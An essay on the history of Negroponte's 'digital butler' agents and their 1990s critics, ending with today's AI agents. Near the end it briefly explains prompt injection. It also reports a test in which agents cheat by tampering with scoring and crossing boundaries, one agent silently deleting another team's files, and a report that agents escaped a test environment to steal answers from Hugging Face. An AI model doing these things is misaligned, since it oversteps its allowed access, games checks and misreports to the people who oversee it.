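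By 1997 the group also had an agent called Letizia, which followed links from the web page a person was reading to look for other pages on subjects that person often read about. Letizia had a model of its user's interests but only made suggestions. Another system, Kasbah, had agents that did business for its users. Somebody selling a U2 album could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price. The group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial for all 15,000 at MIT. Kasbah's agents could close a deal, but Maes described them as working from a few instructions instead of a model of the seller. Negroponte's butler needed both a rich model of its user and the authority to act across a whole household.

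### Is a butler the right model?

Mark Weiser, who headed the computer science laboratory at the research centre Xerox PARC, thought the butler image was a mistake. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, a talk at an event where Negroponte also spoke, Weiser (1992) called a human being an appealing and therefore dangerous model for the ideal computer. He preferred to model it on things people use without noticing, such as their hands and eyes. His alternative was ubiquitous computing, in which each person has hundreds of small computers spread through their surroundings, some no bigger than a sticky note.

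Weiser used an aeroplane to illustrate the difference between an agent and ubiquitous computing. An agent would act like a co-pilot and call out "collision, go right and down" when another aircraft came too close. Ubiquitous computing would give the pilot a better cockpit, with a constant background display of the surrounding airspace, so that avoiding other planes would be as natural as not walking into a wall.

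Weiser also attacked the assumption behind the user model. He said people muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice, so it is a myth that they know what they want and that a clever assistant could help them get it. This is a serious problem for an agent that learns from habits, but it matters less for repetitive jobs, such as sorting mail from the same senders. Weiser allowed that an agent might be the better model for filtering information and for controlling other people's access to him. Those are the jobs of Negroponte's two main examples, the Daily Me and the telephone butler.

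In *Digital Fables and Foibles*, Negroponte answered unnamed people who, he wrote, presented ubiquitous computing as the opposite of interface agents. He said the two were "one and the same". In his house of the future, a telephone would never ring in an empty room. If the owner was at home and the butler chose to connect a call, the nearest doorknob might say "Excuse me, madam" and put it through. If an early flight to Dallas was delayed, the alarm clock would ring later and the car service would be notified.

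The alarm clock supports Negroponte's claim fairly well, because nobody gives a command or talks to an assistant, and Weiser too had wanted computers that anticipated people's needs without commands. The talking doorknob does not support it, because it still interrupts people, as a servant would, wherever the designer hides the computer. Negroponte showed that the two ideas can work together, but Weiser's cockpit example shows that they are different.

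Erickson offers a way to resolve the argument by separating what a program does from how it presents itself. A scheduling program could appear as an electronic secretary who negotiates with callers, or it could apply the same rules behind a shared calendar that shows only the free slots. Weiser's objection to human-like computers applies to the secretary but hardly to the calendar.

### Shneiderman's case for control

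Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 and defended the approach against Maes at two conferences in 1997. He wanted actions to be quick, reversible and visible within a tenth of a second. In his FilmFinder, 1,500 films appeared as dots arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

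Shneiderman's better example was a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland's juvenile justice system by age and by how many days they had waited for a decision. Some of the dots formed lines, which his team took for a bug, but those dots turned out to be young people arrested on the same day, in the same county, in drug raids. He argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate everything a person sees at a glance.

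Maes replied that Shneiderman had chosen tidy collections of data and professional users. The web, she argued, was enormous, disorderly and constantly changing, so nobody could lay it all out on a screen, and many of the people using it could not program a video recorder. She added that people do not want to do every job themselves, however good the tools, and that she would not repair her own car even if its engine had a perfect interface. But she did not see agents as a replacement for direct manipulation. An agent could highlight promising films in Shneiderman's display, and the user could ignore its suggestions.

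Shneiderman's deeper concern was responsibility. If people cannot predict what a system will do, he said, they cannot answer for the result, and in cockpits and nuclear control rooms they switch off automatic systems they don't understand. Maes accepted that users must understand their agents and be able to overrule them. She had kept to tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right.

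Even low-stakes software ran into the problem Shneiderman described. Erickson watched people use DowQuest, a commercial service that searched over 350 news sources. They could type a question in plain English, then pick good articles and ask for more like them. The software seemed to understand the question but only matched its less common words. When the first list included obviously irrelevant articles, some people decided the system was useless and never tried it again, so they missed the search for similar articles, which worked much better. Others saw the article they had picked at the top of the new list and assumed there was nothing else to find. Erickson gives no counts, but his account suggests a risk for Negroponte's estate agent, whose customers might also leave before its choices improve.

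By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes had moved closer together, and neither was defending anything that looked like a butler. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as the controls behaved predictably. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible. Her example was Firefly, an entertainment service from a company she had helped found, which recommended films without showing a character on screen.

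### The design in 2026

Most parts of Negroponte's design now exist, though rarely in one product. Some phones can answer an unknown caller, ask what the call is about and show the reply to their owner. Voice assistants can follow fluent speech from people they have never heard before, and a chatbot with access to somebody's mail can usually work out who "that Spencer fellow" is. AI agents accept a goal in ordinary language, use a browser and other software to reach it, and pass parts of the job to other agents. The user model is less complete. Several assistants keep notes on their users between conversations, but each company generally keeps its own set, and an assistant normally has access only to the mail, diary and files that its user has connected. Many agents also stop for approval before they buy something or send a message, which preserves some of the user control that Shneiderman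 wanted. People still do most things on a phone or computer by tapping and clicking, and still do much of their own browsing.

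## The dangers he saw, his critics and his influence

Negroponte's agents needed a detailed record of their owner's habits and acquaintances, and he saw that other people might get hold of it. In "Less Is More", his 1994 column on digital butlers, he wrote that people would happily keep an all-knowing agent in a pocket or a car but were right to worry about one that ran on the wider network. In a passage at Elon University, he pointed out that enough butlers and maids had testified against former employers to show that the most trusted servants know the most.

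His remedy was for a "credible third party", perhaps a telephone company such as AT&T, to pass on useful advertising and news while keeping its customers' identities confidential, according to another extract at Elon University. This only moves the problem, because the third party then holds the records that others want. AT&T also turned out to be an unlucky example. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired technician, disclosed that the company had helped the National Security Agency copy internet traffic at its building in San Francisco.

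### Double agents

Negroponte returned to the subject in March 1995 with "Double Agents". He expected electronic servants to gossip as human ones do, but at the speed of light. He wrote that Blockbuster, American Express and the local telephone company could pool their records in a few keystrokes, then add every card payment, supermarket checkout and postal delivery. Sooner or later, he wrote in the passage held at Elon University, "you are but an approximation of your own computer model". Data brokers now sell pooled records much like these.

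He thought agents could also give people more control. Marketers were using people's purchases to guess why they had bought things. In the future, according to Elon University, a person could tell an agent what she wanted and when, and the agent would alert sellers without identifying her. This fits badly with his own comparison to an estate agent, who has to discover what a buyer wants.

In the column, Negroponte distinguished agents that stay at home, in a watch or a radio, from agents that travel the network carrying messages. The home agent would read information broadcast to everybody and keep what suited its owner, so it could be more or less sealed off. He worried about the travelling agent. In the extract at Elon University, he wrote that it had to be tamper-proof or people would kidnap it, and that courts would one day agonize over whether it could testify against its owner.

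Both fears were reasonable, though he admitted they sounded silly in 1995. Police in Arkansas sought recordings from a murder suspect's Amazon Echo speaker in 2016. The closest equivalent to kidnapping an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will obey them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for prompt injection.

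Negroponte also recommended codes, which he said could be simple and still secure. According to Elon University, he tried to prove this by putting 105 rows of 12 bits on the spine of *Being Digital* and betting readers that they would never decode the message. The bet proved little, because a 1,260-bit message in a private code may be too short for anyone to decode, whereas agents would need codes that stayed secure after millions of messages.

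John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid later argued in *The Social Life of Information* that even good encryption is not enough. They give the example of DigiCash, a company with excellent encryption for online payments that filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Someone still has to check who may use a key and whether it remains valid, and that takes institutions as well as mathematics.

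### Half a sentence on privacy

*Being Digital* puts most of its warnings in its epilogue, "An Age of Optimism". Negroponte expected invasions of privacy, data theft and abuse of intellectual property. Worst of all, he thought, automated systems would take many jobs, and offices would change as much as factories already had. He added that computers "are not moral" and cannot resolve questions such as the rights to life and death.

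He then called the digital age a force of nature and gave four reasons to welcome it, which Elon University preserves. He said it was decentralizing, so central authority would lose power. It was globalizing, and governments would become both larger and smaller than the nation-state. It was harmonizing, because separate disciplines and businesses had begun to collaborate and children could make friends at any distance. Above all, it was empowering, since it gave people access, mobility and the ability to change things. These reasons do little to answer the warning about jobs, because a clerk replaced by a program gains little from better relations between companies.

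Reviewers noticed the imbalance. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Life Is About More Than 'Being Digital'*, from March 1995, the technology writer Simson Garfinkel found that the book gave electronic privacy only half a sentence, with the other half on intellectual property. Negroponte had written that anyone who had his address, income, purchases, drinking habits and taxes had "a demographic unit of one". Garfinkel thought some people would find that frightening, while Negroponte found it liberating because it allowed a computer to serve him better. Garfinkel also saw a bias towards big companies, which he connected with the Media Lab's sponsors, but he called the book the finest explanation of the digital revolution so far. His complaint about privacy is fair to the book but less fair to Negroponte, whose column "Double Agents" appeared in the same month as the review.

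The British journalist Bryan Appleyard objected to the optimism itself. In *Disembodied democracy awaits*, Appleyard (1995) took Negroponte and Wired to be saying both that the world was about to change utterly and that this was good. The first claim could be true without the second, so this is a sound criticism of the epilogue, because a force of nature can just as easily be destructive. Appleyard weakened his criticism by comparing Wired's talk of beginning the world again with the French Terror, Stalinism and the Khmer Rouge, none of which was brought about by digital technology.

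The idea of machine servants bothered a reviewer for The New York Times, who called the book "technically fascinating but psychologically somewhat sinister" and asked whether people really wanted "slave machines organizing our lives". *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, a 2025 interview with Negroponte in Corporate Board Member, quotes the review.

Negroponte half agreed that he had neglected the risks. When Bass raised the epilogue in November 1995, Negroponte said people called it an afterthought, and "it's true these issues weren't uppermost in my mind". He had probably thought about them more since the book came out. He told Bass that privacy was the "dark side of the Net". It might be easier to protect with bits than with atoms, but people could also lose it faster. In March he had told the journalist J. D. Lasica that "privacy is the big one" (*The revolution will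 be digitized*, 1995). Lasica also asked if society might split into a technical elite and everybody else. Negroponte replied, "No, because it will not happen that way," and did not elaborate.

### Smarter than people, but not conscious

Bass found Negroponte's talk of butlers and chauffeurs "classist" and asked what would happen if computers became masters instead. Negroponte answered that people delegate all the time to those who know more than they do. "I sure hope the pilot knows more about airplanes than I do," he said, adding that computers would likewise know more than people about many subjects.

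Negroponte was keen on self-reproducing computers and artificial life, "the sooner the better". He doubted that robots that once carried groceries would start throwing paving stones, or that supercomputers would keep people as pets. The roboticist Hans Moravec believed that people would retire once computers were smarter than them, and that the computers would then become smarter still. Negroponte accepted that "machines will be smarter than people", but thought the issue had more to do with consciousness and volition than intelligence. He did not believe in artificial consciousness.

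The comparison with a pilot shows that knowing more than someone is not the same as ruling them. But passengers have other reasons to trust a pilot, and software agents in 1995 had nothing comparable. An examiner has tested the pilot, a second pilot sits beside her, investigators will study any crash, and her own life is at risk. Brown and Duguid make the same point about trust in cash machines. Hardly anyone can judge whether a particular machine is reliable, so people rely on the bank behind it and on the bank's regulators.

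Brown and Duguid recount that American Airlines' reservation system, Sabre, supposedly searched all available flights but subtly favoured the airline's own. A traveller with good reason to trust the pilot could still have been misled by the software that chose the flight. Brown and Duguid ask how anybody could tell that an agent had not become "a double agent", apparently without knowing that Negroponte had used the phrase as a title.

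Brown and Duguid also doubt that software can follow instructions as well as a good human assistant. People rarely give complete orders, and they depend on helpers to disobey sensibly when circumstances change. A stockbroker might hold back an order in a market with too few buyers, whereas an online system would carry it out. If the agent has more freedom, somebody must answer for what it does, and the owner may be unable to find out what it did or why. They call this "autonomy without accountability" for the software and accountability without control for its owner. According to the sociologist Sherry Turkle, in a passage at Elon University, some people who tried Pattie Maes's agents at the Media Lab asked if they would be liable for their agents' transactions. One businessman, thinking of Richard Nixon's tapes, wanted a regular check on what sensitive information his agent held.

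Negroponte's inference that machines without consciousness pose no danger is weaker than his comparison with a pilot. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test of how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and an agent runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

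| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Nobody has established whether any of these models is conscious, but Negroponte's argument fails either way. If they are not, software can do harm its users never asked for without being conscious, and if they are, he was wrong about artificial consciousness. Deleting a colleague's files is much less serious than throwing paving stones, but InternetUA (2026) mentions a more serious case in its report on the Gray Swan results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

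Volition is a better guide to the danger, if it means only that a program chooses its own way to a goal. Researchers were already building programs to do that. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (1995), Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, listed the qualities people wanted in an agent, including accepting a broad request, deciding how to satisfy it and starting work unprompted. They had also written a paper on rules to stop an agent from damaging a computer, according to New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994). They evidently thought software could do damage without being conscious.

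### Lanier on people who act dumb

Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", thought intelligent agents were dangerous because they change how their users think. He called the idea of such agents "both wrong and evil" and named Negroponte's Wired columns among the places that promoted it. His *Agents of Alienation* argues that a person who defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart starts to think of it as a person, and then of herself as something like the program. She ends up keeping to the tastes and tasks that it can represent, and it appears to understand her because she has simplified herself to fit it.

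Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners went out of their way to enter notes such as "Call Mom!" that suited its database. He applied the same reasoning to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human being by their typed answers. If the judge fails, the computer may have become smarter or the judge stupider, and Lanier thought the test could not show which.

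Lanier relied on observation rather than measurements, and an unconscious change in personality would be hard to measure. He gave a better example in *My Problem with Agents*, which he wrote for Wired. Many people already arranged their finances to score well in the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. But they did this knowingly and stood to gain a loan.

Lanier would have been satisfied if users could see and edit the profile an agent kept of them, but he argued that the software would then no longer be an agent. He was probably wrong about that, since several current assistants let people read and delete what they have stored, and people still call them agents. His willingness to accept editable profiles also puts him closer to Negroponte than either seems to have realized, because "Double Agents" had proposed that people tell the software how to model them.

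According to Lanier, the only source for this, Negroponte called it "irresponsible" to present these arguments in public "because it could mislead people". Lanier also reports a more substantial argument from Negroponte and Maes, that agents would give ordinary people the kind of staff only the rich could afford. He answered that the truly disadvantaged needed food and shelter, and that advertisers would soon spoil the benefit for everybody else. Advertising agencies would find out how agents made their choices and design material to attract them, "like flowers wooing bees", much as consultants now tailor websites to rank higher on Google. People without that knowledge would become invisible.

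Maes gave a fuller reply in a 1990s interview with Edge. She said she used the word "agent" partly as a warning, because an agent may not do a job the way its user would. She accepted that people lose skills they hand over, as they had with mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. She did not mind forgetting how to check the fridge for milk, but wanted people to be more careful about handing over the choice of music or news. On privacy, she said that users would own their profiles and approve each request for them under a standard that Firefly and Netscape had proposed and Microsoft had joined. Her interviewer, John Brockman, suggested that this was naive, and he was right, because browsers never widely adopted the standard.

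### Sunstein on the Daily Me

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the Daily Me the starting point of his 2001 book *Republic.com*. He worried more about what happens when everybody has a personal newspaper than about its effect on any one reader. He argued that a democracy needs citizens to come across subjects and opinions they would not have chosen, and to share some experiences. Otherwise they have little to discuss, and people who talk only to those who agree with them tend to become more extreme.

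Lanier had predicted part of this. He wrote that an agent would have a cartoon model of its owner and would therefore show the owner a cartoon version of the world. It would reduce an interest in Balinese ritual to an interest in travel, and the owner would end up with a travel game show.

Maes conceded the point about the individual reader. She told Edge that an agent that kept supplying what somebody liked could produce "tunnel vision", until the person read only one type of story. Her group had therefore built a second version of its personal newspaper, in which the agent highlighted promising articles but left the others on the page. This is a sensible remedy for tunnel vision, but it answers Sunstein's objection only if readers begin with the same newspaper, and Negroponte's version had no common edition. He expected people to browse on a Sunday afternoon, but only for pleasure, and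 they could skip it.

### How much influence did he have?

Negroponte did not invent software agents. Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, coined the term "intelligent agent" in the 1960s, according to *from the HOTT-list*, a 1994 press digest. Negroponte did have an early claim to part of the idea. The Independent noted that *The Architecture Machine*, which he wrote in 1968, described highly personalized systems that could interact intelligently with their owners. He may not have been the first to picture the agent as a butler. In 1990 the BBC showed *Hyperland*, a film by the novelist Douglas Adams in which Tom Baker played a software agent dressed as a butler.

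Negroponte did a great deal to make the idea of software agents as butlers familiar. New Scientist began its 1994 survey of agents with his prediction, made at a Hewlett-Packard conference, that computing would be "100 per cent driven by delegating". It judged that Maes's news agents came much closer to his butler than did programs that scheduled telescopes or monitored the Spanish electricity grid. Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine's *The Butler Did It* (1995) reprinted the butler passage beside its review of his book. In *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, the media critic Douglas Rushkoff described the "conventional wisdom" on agents as "conjured by MIT's Media Lab" and a programming book from IBM.

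Researchers quoted him too, mostly to motivate their own work. Etzioni and Weld named him and the computer scientist Alan Kay as visionaries who had seen the limits of direct manipulation. They quoted him saying that he knew how to make a bed properly but cherished the chance to delegate it, and felt the same about filing and email. But they took their list of an agent's defining qualities from other researchers. They called their own program, the Internet Softbot, a concierge, and it worked out a sequence of commands to meet a user's request.

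Wired's readers had other sources for the idea of intelligent agents. The magazine's 1994 "Hype List" traced the fashion for agents to an Apple promotional video and its revival to General Magic, a Californian software company. The extract at Elon University warns that promising people an intelligent agent risked great disappointment, as database companies had found when they promised that their software would understand plain English.

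The agents that sold were shopping assistants. By December 1996, according to Hedberg's *Agents for sale* (1996), more than half a million people had Firefly agents to help them buy music, films and other goods. The Irish Times' *Better get yourself an agent* counted about 30 recent books on agents, but its working example was Jango, which compared prices at dozens of online shops. Wired reported in 1997 that agents had become tools for shopping and advertising. Firefly came out of Negroponte's laboratory, so he did influence these products, though more through Maes's research than through his column. There is much less evidence that his views on consciousness influenced anyone.

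Negroponte has been modest about his originality. In the 2025 interview with Corporate Board Member, he recalled that MIT's president had read *Being Digital* and told him, "It's amazing how there is so little new in it". Negroponte agreed that he had been describing the place where he lived more than seeing the future. The remark supports the view that he was mainly a popularizer of ideas that were new to most people who bought the book, though some of those ideas were familiar at MIT because his own laboratory had worked on them for years.

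Negroponte was 81 at the time of the interview and had never opened ChatGPT. "I've just felt no need to do it," he said. He promised to try it and report back if it had a huge impact on him, and the interviewer had heard nothing by publication. When asked how semi-autonomous agents would change people's relations with machines, he talked about mobile phones. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was "certainly" on its way, but did not say how it would affect people. Humour was the part of AI that had always interested him, and he felt the field had neglected it. He remained "pretty optimistic" and could not remember ever being much of a pessimist.
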